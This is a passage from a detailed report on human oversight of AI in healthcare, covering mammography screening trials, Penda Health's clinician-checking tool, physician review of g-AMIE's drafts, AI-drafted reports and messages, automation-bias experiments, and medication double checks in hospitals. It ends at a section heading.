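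Finding a growing tumour years earlier helps the patient, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment. MASAI probably did some of both. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* counts 270 early-stage invasive cancers in the AI group against 217 in the comparison group, many of which could have become dangerous. But the 2023 analysis also counted 60 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the comparison group, and some of these never progress. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because fewer tumours should be left to find if AI found them early.

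The trial also tested the routing, the visible scores and the marks together. The routing may have saved the work while the marks found the extra cancers, in which case a hospital that adopted only the routing would save work without finding the extra cancers. Radiologists at a single centre read all the mammograms, which came from one make of machine. Nearly all 16 radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. Miranda Gómez adds that the trial hasn't evaluated cost-effectiveness, so it is unknown whether the saved readings cover the price of the software. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe.

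### Other ways to divide the reading

As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Other kinds of study suggest that its workload savings are repeatable, but its gain in detection may not be.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings. Programmes that used AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as those with ordinary double reading and recalled the same share of women. For programmes that used AI to sort cases, as MASAI did, the detection ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), whereas MASAI's radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI. Many of the pooled studies were retrospective, so they couldn't show how a radiologist's judgment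 changes when an AI score is on the screen. This might explain part of the difference.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than MASAI by letting low-risk mammograms pass without human reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI alone read about two-thirds of the examinations. According to the summary on cancer.fr (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the study's standard.

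The extra recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. For every 1,000 women screened that way, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed stable and the workload fell by 65.5%. A recall means more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, so with ordinary mammography, extra work in the clinic offset some of the reading work saved.

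AI can also stand in for the second reader on every mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with Google's mammography system and 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram.

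Any AI that routes cases to reviewers has this weakness, because its threshold determines both how much people read and what they never see. Transpara's developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score from 1 to 10. In MASAI, 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. If a full tenth had scored 10, radiologists would have done about 1,100 more second readings in the 2023 analysis. If even fewer had scored 10, the AI would have saved more work, but nobody would have noticed the cancers missed as a result until they appeared as interval cancers.

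AI can add work too, if a programme keeps both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading and made the AI an independent check, but it saved no readings. It might suit a programme that misses many cancers and has enough staff. In Germany, for example, double reading caught only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

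Britain is now testing AI as a replacement for the second human reader. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported the launch of the trial on 23 November 2026. The trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). With more than six times as many women as MASAI, it should give a much clearer answer on interval cancers.

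### An AI system that checks clinicians

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship and treats conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Penda's AI Consult checks clinicians' work rather than an AI's, but its designers had to solve the same problems as designers of oversight for AI systems. They had to work out when to check, which problems justified an interruption and how to get clinicians to act on warnings.

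*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first version, from February 2024, in which clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5 and judged none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

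The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit in the background. A green tick means the AI has found no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up signals a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged. Penda's first design had no green tick, and in testing clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

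Penda also had to move the check earlier. The developers first tried running it when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. The check now runs when the clinician clicks out of a field, such as diagnosis or medications, after filling it in. This helps only if clinicians write their notes during the visit, so Penda coached those who used to write them afterwards, when the patient might already have the medicine.

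Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fast model, over slower ones that reason for longer, because a late warning is of little use. Responses slowed badly when many clinicians began using the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Penda set the thresholds by giving the model examples of what should count as green, yellow or red. Thresholds that were too sensitive risked alert fatigue, a familiar problem with older hospital software. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, continued to trigger red alerts because a clinician can hardly make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history had also triggered red alerts in testing. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians took histories, so the team relaxed the threshold. The team also fixed a fault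 in which dismissing a red alert triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which could set off one pop-up after another.

At first, clinicians with the tool mostly carried on as before. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, so it could count the red alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35–40% of visits initially ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

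Clinicians with the tool also learned from it. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which means they were avoiding some errors before the AI could point them out. But the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts had regressed by the end of the study.

### Two studies of the same tool

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in the same network four days after that study ended. Where the table compares two groups, the result with AI comes first.

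| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Effort to get clinicians to act on alerts | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |
| Quality of decisions, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74 times) and treatment plan (1.71 times) |
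| Patients | 3.8% against 4.3% not feeling better after about a week | 2.2% against 2.0% with treatment failure within 14 days |
| Median visit | 16.4 against 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

In the 2025 study, 108 outside physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings imply that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. The median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with AI, so preventing one treatment error took very roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time. Whether that time was well spent depends on whether the typical error would have led to a hospital stay or was only a forgotten follow-up date. The same minutes also prevented errors in diagnosis and history-taking, so the 48-minute figure understates the benefit.

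The ratings call for caution because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They also found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red rating for treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green tick, so a clinician who took green to mean no errors would often be wrong. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

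Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial didn't show a difference.

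The AI group had slightly more failures but an odds ratio below 1, because the ratio is adjusted for clinic and clinician and patients were unevenly spread. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. After adjustment, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The model cost $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, though neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The check added at most a minute to the median visit. It is unclear why it added more than three minutes in the earlier study. The two teams may have measured visits differently, or clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts or less attentive to them.

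### Why better notes did not make patients healthier

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, so false alarms can't explain most of the resistance. But the panel also rated 4.2% of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following every alert would have meant acting on some bad advice.

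Coaching might have helped reduce treatment errors. In the first month of the 2025 study, before Penda began its campaign, errors were only 4.3% lower with AI, a difference that could have been chance. Afterwards they were 12.7% lower. During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another respiratory assessment. The system wasn't displaying red alerts reliably at the time, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them.

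Better notes don't always mean better care. Physicians in both studies judged clinicians' decisions from their notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. If a clinician who has always told patients when to come back starts recording that advice, the notes contain one fewer error, but the patient's care hasn't changed. The trial found no clear differences in specific treatments, such as antibiotics for fever and drugs for malaria or high blood pressure, but those comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real effect.

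Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. If treatment errors caused half of all treatment failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, it would prevent about 6 of the 94 failures in a group the size of the trial's comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, which would mean preventing 47.

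Whether patients go elsewhere for care is not always a good guide to the quality of the care they received. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and were satisfied when they got one. A tool that reduces such prescriptions could improve care and still cause more patients to go elsewhere.

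The comparison group in the trial may also have performed better than it would have without AI. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange advice. Some in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the study that had just ended, and would have kept whatever they learned from it. A configuration error also gave some clinicians in the comparison group temporary access to the tool.

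A larger trial could overcome some of these problems, but simulations after the first results suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions, because these events were so rare. Only 31 patients in the two groups died or went to hospital, 14 with AI and 17 without. The investigators decided not to extend the trial.

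## Experiments in which people approve an AI's drafts

At Penda, the AI checked decisions that clinicians had already made. Many hospitals are trying the reverse, where an AI writes the first draft and a clinician approves it. This saves work only if checking a draft takes less time than writing one, and it is safe only if the clinician notices when a draft is wrong. Few studies have measured both how long checking takes and how often clinicians miss errors.

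### An AI takes the history and a physician signs

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests what might be wrong with them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, which asks questions but may not give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A separate AI program checks every message and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reviews both.

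The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which Google designed with the help of ten practising physicians. It shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The note has four standard parts: the patient's account, the objective findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

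Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. They approved messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and messages from early-career physicians in 80% of scenarios. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text.

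That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the time for a full consultation comes from an earlier study of AMIE. Physicians also normally talk to patients instead of typing, so the time saved over an ordinary visit is unknown. In the new study, reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were wordier. The physician therefore saves time mainly because someone else takes the history. A nurse practitioner would save the physician at least as much time, but using the AI saves the nurse practitioner's time too.

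Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's cases in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' cases improved it more often, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One reason may be that g-AMIE left less to correct. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two human groups.

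Some of the edits rated as harmful may also have made no difference to the patient's care. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another, and a rater could mark a note down for that. g-AMIE sometimes invented or left out details, about as often as the human clinicians misremembered them, but Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected the invented details.

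None of this shows that g-AMIE is better than a clinician. Stutz and Harris (2025) point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that Google built the procedure around the AI, and that the human clinicians had no training in it. Physicians in particular aren't used to interviewing a patient without saying what they think is wrong.

### Watching live or reviewing later

Because g-AMIE withholds advice, its diagnostic errors don't reach the patient before the physician reads the case. The physician can therefore review several cases in a row between appointments. But patients have to wait for the review, and some can't. The simulation didn't measure waiting time. Reviewers said the procedure gave them too few ways to contact a patient or arrange more urgent care.

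The French health company Alan supervises its chatbot, Mo, much more closely. Vedadi and colleagues write that a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit replies or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and the service excludes high-risk conversations.

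Meeting a deadline like this requires doctors to be idle some of the time. If rating a reply takes two minutes and the doctor is busy 90% of the time, the simple queue formula gives an average wait of 18 minutes, which is too long. At 80%, the average falls to eight minutes, although some replies would still miss the deadline.

Supervision was closer still in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that 100 patients with new, non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE before seeing their doctor. A physician watched each chat over a video call with screen-sharing and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of immediate harm, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the chat could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to end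 it. No physician had to intervene in any of the 100 chats.

No conversation had to be stopped, which is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 a day in a service with 1,000 daily chats. A safe chat also doesn't always lead to the right diagnosis. AMIE's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, so the doctor who saw the patient afterwards often still had to find the right one.

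A physician who watches an entire chat saves no time on it. Constant supervision made sense in a first test on real patients, which was meant to find out whether the AI was safe to talk to. In routine use, physicians would spend less time if they supervised live only the conversations that could turn dangerous and reviewed the rest later. Neither study tested such a combination.

### Where checking uses up the saving

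Radiology has the best evidence that drafts save time in practice. At Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network around Chicago, an AI system drafted reports on X-rays within seconds, and radiologists could edit the draft instead of dictating a report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports written with the drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without them. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. According to Northwestern Engineering (2025), some radiologists gained as much as 40%.

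The AI drafts didn't seem to lower the quality of the reports. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones, though these counts include only errors that someone noticed.

The drafts weren't assigned at random, so the radiologists who used them may have been the ones most likely to benefit. But radiologists without access to the drafts didn't get faster over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else caused the improvement. The time saved could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds per report.

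The same team later tested drafts for CT scans, which take longer to report. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results from 52,230 scans. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, and radiologists made later corrections at the same rate as before.

The results were different for replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports how long 100 clinicians at the University Medical Center in Groningen, in the Netherlands, took to write 919 replies. The clinicians saw an AI draft beside each patient's message and could start from it or from a blank page. The table gives median times, so the parts don't add up exactly to the totals.

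| | Started from a blank page | Started from the draft and kept at least 10% | Started from the draft and kept less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 227 | 302 |
| Reading before starting | 34 s | 53 s | 54 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 74 s | 100 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft finished about as quickly as those who started from a blank page. They wrote their replies 14 seconds faster, but only after spending 19 seconds longer reading. In more than half of the replies that started from the draft, clinicians discarded nearly all of it, and these replies took longest. Even clinicians who started from a blank page had a draft on the screen, so the study can't show how long they would have taken without the AI.

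New York University researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians a little time on replies to patients. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts they saw, and that replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. At that rate, clinicians would save roughly 24 seconds on each of 19 replies for every 100 drafts they saw, or less than eight minutes in total. Glancing at each of the other 81 drafts for six seconds would cancel that saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the paper behind these figures, adds that the system also wrote drafts for messages that never got a reply, which were 80% of the total.

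These results fit the wider literature. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and saved time only inconsistently. Many still felt that the drafts had lightened their workload. They may be right, since correcting a reply can be less tiring than starting one, but this feeling is a poor measure of how much time they saved.

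The amount of editing doesn't explain why drafts save time on reports but often don't on messages. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the family physician Tim Burdick guesses that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text. But Northwestern's radiologists typically made changes equal to 31% of the words in drafts for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, and still saved time on both. In Groningen, clinicians who kept part of a draft typically used 86% of its words and saved almost no time.

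Length is a likelier explanation. A radiology report contains many routine sentences that the radiologist would otherwise have to dictate, while the Groningen clinicians' own replies had a median of 34 words. Reading a 50-word draft takes much of the time needed to write 34 words. The draft may also miss the point, and then the physician has to work out the reply anyway. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

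### How often reviewers let errors through

Experiments with planted errors can reveal whether reviewers are saving time only because they have stopped checking. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises one such simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal with each error properly, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

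These physicians caught 25–35% of the errors, far below the 80% assumed in the earlier break-even example. With a 30% catch rate, the break-even error rate in that example rises from 3.1% to 8.3%. Inattentive review is therefore less safe and much harder to justify as a way of saving work.

Bad AI advice can also make diagnosis less accurate, even among physicians who have learned how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which some physicians received AI advice with planted errors and others received error-free advice. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk at the Saudi university KAUST, reports that the flawed advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. It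 calls the comparison group "unassisted", but those physicians had AI advice as well. The trial therefore compares bad advice with good advice, and can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI.

The largest effect comes from an older experiment with mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

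Pathologists were much harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct answers more often, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

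The 7% understates the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Still, the procedure may have helped, because the pathologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who reads a finished draft never forms an independent opinion to compare it with.

Hiding doubtful AI output can prevent some errors but cause others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding on treatment for acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored some of that accuracy. But when the AI offered no prediction, clinicians became more likely to leave patients untreated when they needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as Penda's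 clinicians might take a green tick. The problem appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI.

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and in most of them reviewers had far more errors to find than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers might be more careful with real patients, but they might also be less careful when errors are rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for copying in real consultations, after an AI chatbot had interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the AI's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. Doctors could still have wrongly accepted a few bad suggestions that went undetected among many ordinary notes.

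### Is the human in the loop only symbolic?

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet in June 2026 that having a human in the loop works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They say clinicians lack the time to question an AI's output properly, especially in poorer countries, where they may have enormous numbers of patients. They also argue that a single reviewer can't see harms that fall mainly on certain groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority, and that an AI can spread those harms far faster than one biased doctor could. They further object that the clinician takes the blame while the institution that bought the tool escapes it.

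*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example of this pressure. An endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and taking responsibility if the AI turns out to be right, so even a physician who is confident in the diagnosis has a reason to accept the flag.

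The planted-error experiments support much of this argument. If most physicians miss a dangerous error in a short message, requiring a physician to read every message offers less protection than it appears to. But a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that review is symbolic. In the g-AMIE study, the same reviewers, who didn't know whose work they were reading, turned down 20% of messages from early-career physicians and about 7% of those from g-AMIE. The independent raters also thought the early-career physicians' work was worse, so the reviewers were responding to quality. Northwestern's radiologists also did more than sign the drafts, since they rewrote a large part of most of them.

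Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* is the best reply to the Lancet argument. In it, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen accept that a signature alone is worth little and list four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. On this view, review becomes symbolic when a hospital withholds one of them, a problem the hospital can fix.

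This is persuasive for errors that a physician could recognise with enough time, but not for harm to particular groups, because even a well-rested expert can't see a pattern across thousands of patients from one case. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems and institutions to share the legal liability. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians. Both proposals would add to the work of approving and monitoring whole tools. Neither is a reason to stop checking individual drafts, unless the checks do more harm than good.

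*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform doctors who use them. Reviewers of g-AMIE's diagnoses lowered their quality more often than they raised it. But medicine involves more than such tasks. At Beth Israel, AMIE and the doctors did about equally well on diagnosis, while the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could also examine the patient and read the medical record, which AMIE could not. Reviewers can contribute more when they have information the AI lacks than when they only reread its reasoning.

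### What helped reviewers

A structured draft saves more time than a bare answer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists who received only a label, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), saved almost no time because they still had to find the problem on the image and describe it. With the AI's reasoning and a partly completed report, radiologists finished reports on abnormal X-rays in about two and a half minutes instead of five and a half. But g-AMIE's notes were long, which made them slower to review, and physicians found the reviewing mentally demanding.

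Reviewers also need access to the original source. The physicians who helped design g-AMIE's cockpit asked for the full transcript so that they could check the note against what the patient had said. Having the transcript probably helped them catch invented details, but Google didn't test the cockpit without it, so the transcript's contribution is unknown.

Warnings about specific drafts can direct reviewers' attention to the ones that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points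 higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two cues separately, so the effect of each is unknown. The traffic light also depends on the accuracy of the other models, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make physicians less careful than no light at all.

Finally, correcting or refusing a draft has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. The endocrinologist with the thyroid scan faces the same problem with much higher stakes. g-AMIE's cockpit reduced this problem by letting physicians edit the text directly, or decline to send the message and ask for a follow-up consultation. But they still couldn't ask the patient a quick question, which might have settled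 some doubts without a second consultation.

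## Second checks, alerts and checklists in hospitals

Hospitals had oversight layers long before they had AI, and researchers have measured several of them on wards. One of the most common is the medication double check, in which a second nurse must check a medicine before the first can give it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to American hospitals of the 1960s, which borrowed redundancy from engineering. Two checkers seemed obviously better than one, and for decades hardly anyone tested this on a ward.

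### What observers saw

In 2016, Westbrook's team shadowed 298 nurses in a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer compared the observers' records with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses had received a second check. Apart from wrong timing, any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error.

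Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For another 92.5%, the second nurse did a "primed" check, after hearing part of the answer, such as the name of the drug. The remaining doses had an incomplete check or none.

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After the team adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a primed check had no measurable benefit over a single check. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, so the interval is wide and a modest benefit remains possible. Independent checks were too rare to evaluate.

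Each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so second checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook now puts the figures at about 300 hours and $4.5 million, based on more than 3,000 doses a day. Neither estimate includes the effects of interrupting the second nurse's other work or delaying a child's pain relief.

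A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37 (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it, because a nurse who is unsure of a dose can tell a colleague exactly what to look at. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking and after 6 p.m., and errors are less likely in calm conditions with or without a second check. The team adjusted for 13 factors, but is unlikely to have measured everything that leads a nurse to ask. However, nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, and if they tend to make more errors, the comparison understates the benefit.

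### When the second check really is independent

The same researchers later ran a randomised simulation in which nurses had to check independently. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

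That is about half the gain expected if the two checkers' misses were unrelated, in which case a pair would catch 89%. Nurses with at least five years' experience came close to the expected gain, catching 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs, against an expected 86%. Nurses with less experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, so the second check did not help them.

One explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Westbrook summarises the trial as finding that nurses in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors than nurses working alone. That figure can only refer to each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors.

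The independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Nurses would spend about 44 extra minutes for each additional error they caught if every set contained one error, and more than seven hours if only one set in ten did.

One American hospital stopped requiring double checks in its children's intensive care unit, even for high-risk drugs. It had already run four projects to make nurses follow the procedure properly, according to Patient Safety Solutions, and none had reduced medication events. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, the switch to single checks didn't significantly change deaths, length of stay or the rate of reported events. The average time per check fell from 9.7 minutes to 1.94, and the share of nurses who favoured single checking rose from 59% to 94%. Reported events are a weak measure, though, because removing the second nurse also removes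 someone who might notice an error and report it.

The wider literature doesn't settle whether double checks reduce medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of those linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. No study in the review looked at harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended independent checks, provided that hospitals use them selectively. Independent checks did catch more errors in the 2026 simulation, which supports the institute on that point, but the simulation also suggests that the benefit depends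 on who does the checking.

### Why nurses skip the check or go through the motions

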